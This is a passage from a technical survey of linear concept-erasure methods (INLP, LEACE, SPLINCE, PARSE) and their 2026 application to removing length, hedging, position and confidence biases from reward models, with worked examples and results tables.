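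A nonlinear SVM of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so whether gender seemed to be gone depended on the classifier used to test for it. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to block nonlinear classifiers directly and met the same difficulty. They could block a specific classifier, but the protection did not transfer to others. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, still describe the nonlinear case as largely an open problem.

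INLP can also remove many dimensions and reduce accuracy on the main task. With two classes, each round removes up to one dimension, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds to remove gender from the representations of BERT, a language model. BERT's standard versions have hidden states of 768 or 1,024 numbers, so 300 rounds can remove up to 39% or 29% of the dimensions, respectively. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession from a short biography fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, while a measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095. With simple word counts as the input, the gap also narrowed, but accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

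A second experiment shows how the projection's side effects depend on the correlation between concept and task. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the concept to remove was whether the writer used African American English or Standard American English. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, gave the sad tweets the reverse split, and retrained the last layer after the projection.

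| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap between groups before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is desirable, since the original classifier was presumably using dialect as a shortcut to predict sentiment. But at 80% the accuracy fell to 0.67, well below the 0.76 the original classifier reached when dialect carried no information about sentiment. The projection had probably removed some evidence about sentiment as well.

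### Whether so many rounds were necessary

Ravfogel and colleagues took their results to mean that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues repeated the experiments with a single projection along the difference between the group means, and found that this was enough for linear guarding. The small neural network's accuracy was 81.6%, slightly lower than after INLP. They attribute INLP's inefficiency to the SVMs it trains, whose weights depend mostly on examples near the boundary between the groups. The difference of means uses every example, although a few extreme ones can distort it.

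*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) also found that removing one dimension was enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender. The number of rounds therefore depends more on INLP than on gender. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes this point more generally.

The extra rounds also explain why INLP raised the correlation between the embedding's similarity scores and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489 on a standard test. Its inventors found this surprising, since a projection only discards information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got no such gain from their single projection, but they reproduced it by adding random projections afterwards, so the gain had little to do with gender. A better score on a general test after an edit is therefore not good evidence that the edit removed only what it was supposed to.

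### How a concept classifier picks up task features

A classifier trained to detect a concept can give weight to other features even when the concept alone would be enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough.

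Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the first for the task and the second for the concept. Examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and examples without it lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A classifier that uses only the second number separates the groups perfectly, and the nearest examples are at distance 1 from its boundary. A classifier with equal weights on both numbers, u = (0.71, 0.71), also separates them perfectly, but every example is at distance 1.41 from its boundary. Training for the largest margin produces u because the first number has the same sign as the second in the examples nearest the first classifier's boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

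Projecting out u turns a task readout that ignores the concept, w = (1, 0), into (0.5, −0.5). The new readout has half the original weight on the task and unfairly penalises the concept. The examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which the old readout classified correctly, now both score 0.

If the four positions were equally common, the difference of means would give the direction (0, 1), and removing it would leave w unchanged. If the examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were three times as common as the others, the direction would tilt towards (1, 3), and the edited readout would be (0.9, −0.3). This damage is smaller but of the same kind, so using means still requires balanced examples.

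Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on classifiers whose training examples all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. They froze these classifiers and applied INLP to the hidden states. An ideal removal method would not have affected accuracy. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing, and it fell faster when concept and task were more strongly correlated. On a second task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy again fell to chance at every correlation except zero.

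Enough projections will destroy any representation, so the collapse after many rounds is less informative than what happens in the early rounds. On the synthetic task with a fairly strong correlation, stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy dropped would have left the classifier more sensitive to the concept than before the removal began. Changing the concept in the input moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Similarly, one projection changes the toy readout's weight on the concept from 0 to −0.5.

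### Erasing a concept and editing one readout

Much of this work tried to erase a concept from a representation so that no linear classifier trained on it could recover the concept. Editing a reward head is an easier goal, because it only has to change the scores from one fixed readout. The algebra is the same, as Ravfogel and colleagues note, but even if a neural network can recover gender from the hidden states, the edited readout may not use it.

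To protect a representation, the projection has to remove every direction that some classifier could exploit, but editing a single readout w subtracts only one vector, Pw, however many dimensions the subspace has. Removing the single direction of Pw would give the same edited readout, and directions at right angles to w need no removal. A large subspace mainly adds the risk of removing useful weight, since even a random subspace with 300 of 768 dimensions would remove about 39% of the readout's squared length.

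The effect of a projection also depends on whether the last layer is retrained afterwards. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that if the last layer is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), any two projections that discard the same subspace lead to the same predictions, even if they map the vectors to different places. If the last layer is frozen, the predictions usually differ, which is one reason for covariance-based methods that protect the task while removing a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues' tweet results come from a retrained layer, which could compensate for some of the damage. Kumar and colleagues' frozen classifiers are more like a reward head that developers edit and then use without retraining, as in the 2026 work on projecting biases out of reward models.

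One part of the 2019 objection still applies. Features that tend to occur with the concept but lie outside the removed subspace still affect the score, much as "nurse" stayed close to "receptionist". In the earlier example, the readout is w = (3, 1, 2) and v = (1, 0, 0) represents citing an authority. Suppose that answers with invented citations also tend to have more polished prose, which lies along the second axis, so that the flawed answer minus the sound one is (1, 0.6, 0) on average. The original readout scores the flawed answer 3.6 higher, and the edited readout, (0, 1, 2), still scores it 0.6 higher. The dot product of the edited readout with v is exactly zero, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

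Estimating the direction from these pairs instead gives a vector along (1, 0.6, 0). Removing it brings the pairs' average gap to zero and changes the readout to (0.35, −0.59, 2). The readout now lowers the score for polished prose, even in answers with no citations, and still raises it for an invented citation in plain prose. The algebra guarantees the zero gap, so it isn't evidence that the edit will work on other pairs.

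An average over mixed data can also hide a gap within one part of the data. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that a concept can be hard to recover linearly from a whole dataset but still recoverable within each task class. An edited reward head could similarly raise the scores of flawed answers in law and lower them in medicine, leaving an average gap near zero.

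## From 2023: removing correlation with a concept while protecting the task

Even after an edit completely removes a concept direction, the score can still vary with the concept, as it did above when polished prose accompanied invented citations. From 2023, researchers asked which direction they must remove for the score to stop varying with the concept in a given dataset. They calculated this direction from a covariance. There is more than one way to remove it, and the later methods choose among them to protect other things the score depends on.

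### The covariance condition

Let z be a number that records the concept for each response, either 1 or 0 for a yes/no concept or a graded measure such as length. Let c = Cov(h, z) be the vector of covariances between z and each of the d numbers in the hidden state. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so its covariance with z is the same weighted sum of the entries of c:

Cov(w·h, z) = w·c

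The edited score is therefore uncorrelated with the concept exactly when w′·c = 0.

If z is a yes/no concept present in a share p of the responses, then c = p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are again the two group means. So c is parallel to the difference of means, and the condition means that both groups get the same average score. Subtracting from w its projection onto the difference of means makes these averages equal in one step, on the data used to compute the means.

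The weights of a trained classifier generally don't point along c. Least squares, a simple way to train a linear predictor of z, gives weights along S⁻¹c, where S is the covariance matrix of h. For example, suppose z is the length of an answer, in units that give it a variance of 2, and c = (1, 1, 0). The three numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have variances 4, 1 and 1, so S = diag(4, 1, 1) and the least-squares weights are (0.25, 1, 0). They rely mostly on the second number because the first varies more for reasons unrelated to length. Projecting this direction out of the readout w = (2, 1, 1) gives (1.65, −0.41, 1), which reduces the covariance with length from 3 to 1.24 but doesn't remove it. This helps explain why iterative nullspace projection, which removes classifier weights, needs so many rounds.

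Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that h has zero covariance with a yes/no or categorical concept exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept from h better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. The main step of the proof is that replacing every hidden state with the mean of its group cannot raise a convex loss on average. If the groups have the same mean, the classifier then receives the same input for every example, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

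The restriction to convex losses matters for reward models because the share of correctly ranked pairs is not a convex loss. Suppose a readout scores the flawed answer 1 point above the sound one in nine pairs out of ten, and 9 points below it in the tenth. The average gap is zero, so the score is uncorrelated with the flaw, but it ranks the flawed answer higher in 90% of pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when group means are equal.

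### The edit that changes the scores least

Many readouts satisfy w′·c = 0. Orthogonal projection picks the one whose weights are closest to the original. Belrose and colleagues instead change the hidden states as little as possible, in mean square over the data. They call the method least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. For one concept, it replaces h with

h′ = h − [c·S⁻¹(h − μ) / (c·S⁻¹c)] c

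where μ is the mean hidden state. The bracket is a linear guess at the concept, suitably scaled, and the formula takes away the movement along c that goes with that guess. With several concepts, LEACE first rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance, then projects orthogonally, then undoes the rescaling.

Applying a fixed readout w to h′ gives the same scores, up to a constant that cancels in margins, as applying the following readout to h:

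w′ = w − [(c·w) / (c·S⁻¹c)] S⁻¹c

Minimising the change in the scores gives the same formula. If the edit subtracts δ from w, the mean-square change in the scores is δ·Sδ, ignoring a constant shift. The covariance condition requires δ·c = w·c. Minimising δ·Sδ under that condition makes δ parallel to S⁻¹c, which gives LEACE. Orthogonal projection minimises δ·δ instead, which makes δ parallel to c.

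In the example, c·w = 3 and c·S⁻¹c = 1.25. Orthogonal projection subtracts (1.5, 1.5, 0) and leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), with a mean-square score change of 4 × 1.5² + 1.5² = 11.25. LEACE subtracts 2.4 × (0.25, 1, 0) = (0.6, 2.4, 0) and leaves (1.4, −1.4, 1), with a mean-square score change of 7.2. LEACE moves the weights further (a distance of 2.47 against 2.12) but changes the scores less, because it mostly changes the second weight, where the hidden states vary less. Its scores also correlate more closely with the original ones, at 0.77 against 0.71 for orthogonal projection. The two edits are the same if the hidden states vary equally in every direction.

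A small dataset from Belrose and colleagues shows how much orthogonal projection and LEACE can differ. The first number in the hidden state is +1 or −1, the concept is independently +1 or −1, and the second number is their sum. If we call the first number quality and the concept length, a readout that uses only the second number, w = (0, 1), rewards both. Here c = (0, 1), so orthogonal projection leaves (0, 0) and every answer gets the same score. LEACE leaves (1, 0), which scores quality alone. It can do this because it uses the covariance matrix, which shows that the two numbers share information.

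If software can measure a concept directly, as it can length, an even smaller correction is possible. Belrose and colleagues show that when z is known for every input, the least disruptive edit subtracts a regression on z itself instead of on a guess at z. For a reward model, this means subtracting (c·w / Var(z)) × (z − average z) from each score. In the example, the mean-square change would be 9/2 = 4.5, compared with 7.2 for LEACE. This edit is an ordinary length penalty added after the readout, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It can't be used for flattery or false authority unless something else first labels every answer for that concept.

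### How LEACE performed

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on predicting professions from biographies, using BERT's last layer. After they removed a single dimension, logistic regression could recover gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which reversed about two-thirds of the improvement. The average representations of men and women were still equal across the whole dataset, but they could differ within each profession, and the refitted classifier could use those differences.

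They also removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. They compared this with an orthogonal projection that removes the same covariances, and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text.

| Model | Unedited | Random subspace removed | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
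| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Both methods make part of speech undetectable to linear classifiers at each layer, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference between them to collateral damage from the orthogonal projection. That is reasonable, but the effects of these edits pass through dozens of later layers, where damage can build up.

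An experiment by Holstege and colleagues is closer to editing a reward head. They removed gender from BERT's last layer and kept the existing classifier for 28 professions without retraining it. LEACE had a smaller side effect on accuracy, which fell from 81.31% to 81.07%, compared with 78.35% under orthogonal projection. LEACE also reduced the gap between men and women more, from 14.20 percentage points to 12.12, compared with 13.26 under orthogonal projection.

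Orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, which makes it more stable than LEACE. In early experiments, LEACE made the hidden states at some layers grow until the model's output was no longer a number, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend in some orthogonal projection to prevent this. LEACE can also lengthen a readout. With the S and c of the example, it turns w = (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, −0.8, 0), which is 13% longer. Saillenfest and Lemberger convert LEACE's projection into an orthogonal one before using it, arguing that orthogonal projections preserve the distances between representations. This matters little for a reward head, because no later computation depends on those distances.

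### The data behind S and c

LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to estimate S and c but, as He and colleagues point out, does not automatically extend to new data. If c changes, the covariance may return. Suppose that c = (1, 0.5, 0) in another domain. The covariance with length would then be 2.5 for the original readout, 0.25 for the orthogonally edited one and 0.7 for the LEACE one. LEACE does worse than the orthogonal edit here because its readout cancels a weight of 1.4 against a weight of −1.4, and the cancellation depends on the exact proportions of c.

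If c stays the same but S changes, the score remains uncorrelated with the concept, but LEACE may no longer be the smaller edit. If the variances in the new domain were 1, 4 and 1, the LEACE edit from the old domain would change the scores by 23.4 in mean square, compared with 11.25 for orthogonal projection. A reward model compares answers to the same prompt, and the differences Δh between their hidden states may have a different covariance from that of hidden states across all prompts. To keep changes in margins small, S should be the covariance of Δh.

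S is also hard to estimate. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Belrose and colleagues used about 4 million tokens of text to fit their language-model edits. A few dozen labelled answers are far too few, because with fewer examples than dimensions, a linear rule can normally reproduce the labels exactly, and S⁻¹c (computed with a generalised inverse) then mostly reflects sampling noise. Estimating S doesn't require concept labels, so a developer can use a large unlabelled set of answers for S and a small labelled set for c. Adding a constant to the diagonal of S also helps. As the constant grows, the edit moves from LEACE towards orthogonal projection, while w′·c stays at zero.

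### When good answers have the concept more often

Zero covariance can be the wrong goal when the concept is correlated with the task. Suppose that 80% of the answers citing a source are good and 40% of the rest are. A readout that scores every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0 gives equally good answers the same score whether or not they cite a source, but answers with a citation average 0.8 and the others 0.4. To bring the covariance to zero, the edit has to lower the scores of answers with citations by about 0.4 relative to equally good answers without them, so the edited readout penalises citations.

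He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a task label and a concept are associated, a representation can make the concept linearly undetectable both across the whole dataset and within each task class only if it loses all linear information about the task. The example shows why. If citations make no difference to the average score within good answers or within bad ones, the overall gap in average score between answers with and without citations is (0.8 − 0.4) times the gap between good and bad answers. The overall gap is zero only if good and bad answers have the same average score.

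They tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, classifiers could still detect the concept within task classes after the edit. The mismatch between tests on the whole dataset and tests within classes grew as the concept and task became more strongly associated. A second experiment used chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition, as the concept. After the edit, tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although an attack on the edited representations looked harmless because it predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have.

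Their alternative removes the difference of means separately within each task class. On the X-rays, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost under LEACE, while detection of tubes within a diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's, inside a preset margin. For a reward head, the same idea requires w′ to be orthogonal to two vectors: the difference a citation makes among good answers and the difference it makes among bad ones. Matched pairs that differ only in the citation serve a similar purpose because they hold quality fixed.

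### Text embeddings that serve as classifier weights

In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) also hold the class fixed, and they edit readouts directly. They work with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. To classify images without training data, they write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird", and use its text embedding as that class's weight vector. The class's score is the dot product of this vector with the image's embedding. Projecting the text embedding is therefore the same operation as editing a reward head, except that there is one readout per class.

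The concept directions also come from prompts. In one test, the classes are landbirds and waterbirds and the unwanted cue is the background, because waterbirds mostly appear over water. Chuang and colleagues stack the embeddings of prompts that describe the cue as the columns of a matrix A and remove their span with

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

This is the ordinary orthogonal projection, which needs no images or labels but can remove much of a class weight vector. The highest cosine between a class weight vector and a single cue prompt was 0.85, so projecting out that prompt removes at least 72% of that vector's squared length. Much of what is removed presumably comes from wording that all the prompts share, and this part cancels when one class score is compared with another.

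Because a few prompts give a noisy estimate of a cue, Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and take the differences between their embeddings. Before applying P₀, they shrink the class weights along these differences. A singular direction of the differences with singular value σ keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λσ²) of its weight, where λ sets the strength, so the filter is gradual, like a conceptor. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of class and cue, then average accuracy. In the celebrity data, the task is to predict hair colour and the cue is gender.

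| CLIP version and data | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, celebrities | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| ViT-L/14, birds | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 |
| ViT-L/14, celebrities | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

Calibration raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases. Plain projection lowered it in two. The larger drop was from 75.9% to 61.4%, even as average accuracy rose, but the same pair of numbers appears in the row below, which may be a copying error. The other drop, from 72.8% to 71.1%, is small. The calibrated results are the stronger evidence, and they suggest that well-matched pairs matter more than an exact projection along a poorly estimated direction.

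### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE keeps the overall change small but does not account for how the scores will be used. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE, adds a second condition. The projection must send c to zero and also leave t unchanged, where t = Cov(h, y) is the covariance of the hidden state with a task label y, such as whether an answer is correct. Among the projections that do both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the hidden states least. For a fixed readout, the two conditions give w′·c = 0 and w′·t = w·t.

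Continuing the example, suppose t = (2, 0, 1) and y has a variance of 4.

| Edit | Readout | Covariance with concept | Covariance with task | Mean-square score change | Correlation with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 | 2 | 11.25 | 0.67 |
| LEACE | (1.4, −1.4, 1) | 0 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 0.58 |
| SPLINCE | (1.67, −1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0.61 |

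SPLINCE changes the scores slightly more than LEACE but restores the full covariance with the task. That covariance is an imperfect target, as the last column shows. Orthogonal projection loses the most covariance but ends with the highest correlation because its scores vary much less overall, though other choices of t would give a different order. Multiplying the LEACE readout by 5/3.8 would also restore the covariance, without changing any rankings. The second condition therefore protects the task less than it seems to when a single readout is used only to rank answers.

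The edit can also change the readout a lot if c and t are nearly parallel. Suppose the hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, with c = (1, 0), t = (1, 0.1) and w = (1, 0). The edited readout has to be (0, 10). All its weight is on the second number, which carries little information about the task, so that weight must be ten times the original weight on the first number to keep the same covariance with the task. If c and t are exactly parallel, no edit can satisfy both conditions.

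Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLINCE, LEACE and orthogonal projection all give the same predictions after a refit without a penalty on large weights. The choice between them therefore matters only if the refit includes a penalty or there is no refit. Consistent with this, the methods became indistinguishable in their experiments when the penalty was very weak. When the penalty was tuned on validation data, SPLINCE was more accurate than the other two if the concept and the task were strongly associated. In a set of biographies where the gender and professor labels matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of t, and orthogonal projection kept 0.1%.

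For the case without a refit, they edited the last layer of three Llama language models, which then completed sentences such as "The plumber wanted that". They wanted to stop stereotypes from influencing the choice between "he" and "she" while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". They estimated how much the odds of "he" multiply when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. All three edits reduced the stereotype factor from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, slightly reversing the stereotype's effect. The factual factor, which should have stayed the same, changed as follows.

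| Model | Unedited | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Orthogonal projection did the most damage in every model. SPLINCE kept the most factual information, but in both Llama 2 models it overshot the original level, and LEACE came closer to the original behaviour. Applied to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the factual factor to 78, about five times its original value. A developer who wants the model to rely on facts might welcome this increase, but one who wants to leave non-target behaviour unchanged should count it as a side effect. On the full set of 28 professions, where gender and profession were less closely tied, SPLINCE reached 81.11% without retraining, almost the same as LEACE's 81.07%. Holstege and colleagues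 acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving t should beat LEACE.

### Protecting a retain subspace

Retained concepts can also be protected using directions alone, without a covariance matrix. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) do this to stop an image generator from drawing, for example, garbage trucks while keeping its ability to draw tow trucks. Their method, PARSE, edits the vectors through which the words of a prompt influence the image. It collects a set of directions to erase and a set to retain. Like the class-unlearning method of Hatami and colleagues, it subtracts from each erase direction the part that lies in the span of the retain directions and projects out only the remainders. This leaves every vector in the retain subspace unchanged.

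Applying this to a readout guarantees that the score responds to every retained direction as before, but the readout also keeps the component shared by the two sets. To see how much can remain, take w = (3, 1, 2) again. Let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the direction to erase, for invented citations, and r = (1, 0, 0) the direction to retain, for genuine ones. Subtracting from v its part along r leaves only the second axis to remove.

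| Edit | Readout | Change in score per step along v | Change in score per step along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Project out v | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 | 1.44 |
| Protect r, then project | (3, 0, 2) | 1.8 | 3 |
| Require zero along v and no change along r | (3, −2.25, 2) | 0 | 3 |

Plain projection removes the reward for invented citations but also halves the reward for genuine ones. The protected edit keeps the full reward for genuine citations but also keeps 69% of the reward for invented ones. The edit in the last row, which imposes conditions like SPLINCE's, removes the reward for invented citations and keeps the full reward for genuine ones. To do this, it puts a weight of −2.25 on the second axis, the only feature that distinguishes the two kinds of citation here. As a result, anything else that lies along that axis now lowers the score. If v and r were parallel,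 the protected edit would change nothing.

If the retain directions span the whole space, nothing is left to erase, as in class unlearning. Saha and colleagues retrieve about 40,000 retain concepts on average, far more than the vectors they edit have dimensions, so a usable retain basis must be much smaller than the list of concepts. A reward model developer would face the same limit and would also have to name in advance everything worth protecting.

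Saha and colleagues tested PARSE with and without the protection. PARSE also has a stage that searches for prompts that bring the erased concept back and adds their directions to the erase set. With that stage off, protection slightly weakened the removal of nudity, as the algebra predicts. Three kinds of attack recovered nudity in 24%, 27% and 20% of attempts with protection, and in 22%, 25% and 18% without it. But protection lowered the attacks' success for Van Gogh's style and garbage trucks, which the algebra does not explain.

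With the search stage on, protection improved both removal and preservation in all three cases. For nudity, the strongest attack succeeded in 5.41% of attempts with protection and 6.20% without it. A standard measure of image quality on ordinary captions, where lower is better, was 14.24 with protection and 15.20 without it, compared with 14.23 for the unedited model. The search stage may compensate for what the protection leaves in place, since it keeps adding directions as long as it finds strong ones outside the retain subspace. A one-step edit of a reward head has no such stage, so the results with the search stage off are a better guide to how much protection would weaken removal there.

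## Early 2026: projecting bias directions out of reward models

In March 2026, Fein and colleagues applied the simplest version of the method, orthogonal projection with no covariance matrix and no protected directions, to five publicly available reward models. They tried the same edit on several biases in several models, so their results show both where it works and where it fails.

Four of the five models are recent and rank near the top of public leaderboards. Three come from Skywork's second series and share a training method, but start from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from AllenAI, also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, uses an older language model, DeBERTa.

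For each bias, Fein and colleagues projected a difference of means out of the final hidden state, which is equivalent to editing w. The edit strength α was 1 in every experiment except one on stated confidence.

### Length

The length direction comes from the matched pairs of concise and wordy solutions described earlier, which answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in the concise version and 477 in the wordy one. The researchers also kept an incorrect solution for each problem, and these averaged 184 words.

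The test measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one when the correct solution was in its short or long version. A reward model with no length bias would do equally well with both versions. The table gives the percentages before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
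| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa scored 83.7% mostly by picking the longer solution, since it did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length. The 37-point drop after removing the direction therefore counts as a success. The four newer models had the opposite bias and gave wordy solutions lower scores. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Projection works for both biases without adjustment, because at α = 1 it sets w·v to zero whatever its sign. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

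The direction came only from mathematical material, so tests on other material are more informative. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. On its responses, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose in the newer models, most in AllenAI's (from 0.369 to 0.441) and least in Skywork-Qwen-8B (from 0.296 to 0.305). Fein and colleagues expected this increase, because removing a penalty on length should make scores rise more with length.

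However, the newer models already gave longer responses higher scores on this benchmark, even though they penalised wordiness in mathematics. The edit made scores less independent of length in four of the five models. Some of the correlation between length and score may be legitimate, since a longer answer to an open question is often better, but we can't tell how much from the correlation alone.

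### Hedging and position

All five reward models gave lower scores to hedged answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced how often it outscored a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the same hedge changed that rate by between −1.8 and +3.6 points, depending on the model.

Ideally, a reward model would favour the unhedged version of an answer on questions it can judge well and be more tolerant of hedging elsewhere. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 98.8% of the questions it ranked correctly and 87.2% of those it got wrong. After the edit, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. A likely explanation is that the hedging phrase moves every hidden state roughly the same distance along v, which changes every margin by roughly the same amount. Once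 the projection removes this constant, the smaller part of the margin that varies with the question determines which version scores higher. The separation was weaker on mathematics questions, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

Position bias is a tendency to score an answer differently depending on where it appears in a list of options. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers estimated one direction for each of the positions A to D and made the four orthogonal with Gram–Schmidt. If each position is contrasted equally with the other three, the four differences sum to zero and span only three dimensions. The fourth basis vector would then be only scaled-up error, and removing it would serve no purpose.

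The results for position were mixed. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa, but only from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI, and it rose from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

### The best strength differs between models

In the experiment on stated confidence, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to an answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would score the high-confidence label highest on questions it gets right and the low-confidence label highest on the rest. They measured calibration by the rank correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness, then removed the directions for the three labels at three values of the strength α.

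| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal (α = 1) worked best for the two Qwen-based models, and half removal for the two Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models were already the best calibrated, so their response to stated confidence apparently carried useful information, and full removal eliminated most of it. At α = 1.5 the correlation almost vanished in the four newer models. Values of α above 1 reverse the sign of the response, so these models may have favoured the same label on nearly every question, leaving too little variation for a correlation.

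The results for Skywork-Llama-8B don't support Fein and colleagues' claim that every model improves significantly at some strength α. Its best result is 0.353, compared with 0.350 unedited, and each figure has an uncertainty of 0.009. Choosing the best strength for each model also overstates the gain, because the results for all strengths come from the same examples. A developer would need separate examples to choose α, and would have to choose it again for each model.

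### The non-inferiority test

An edit that removes a bias could also make the reward model less accurate. An ordinary significance test is a poor check for this because its null hypothesis is that accuracy has not changed, and failing to reject that hypothesis may only mean that the sample was small. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies of equivalence, 67% of which had claimed equivalence because a test found no significant difference.

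A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers fix a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept, and the null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least δ. Rejecting it supports the claim that the loss is smaller than δ. If the estimated loss is L and its standard error is s, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires roughly

L + 1.645s < δ

A loss of 2 points with a standard error of 1 point passes if δ is 5 but fails if δ is 3, because 3.6 is less than 5 but more than 3. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* points out that a treatment can pass even when it is definitely worse than the old one. The choice of δ therefore matters, and *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that medical researchers must justify it and set it while planning the trial.

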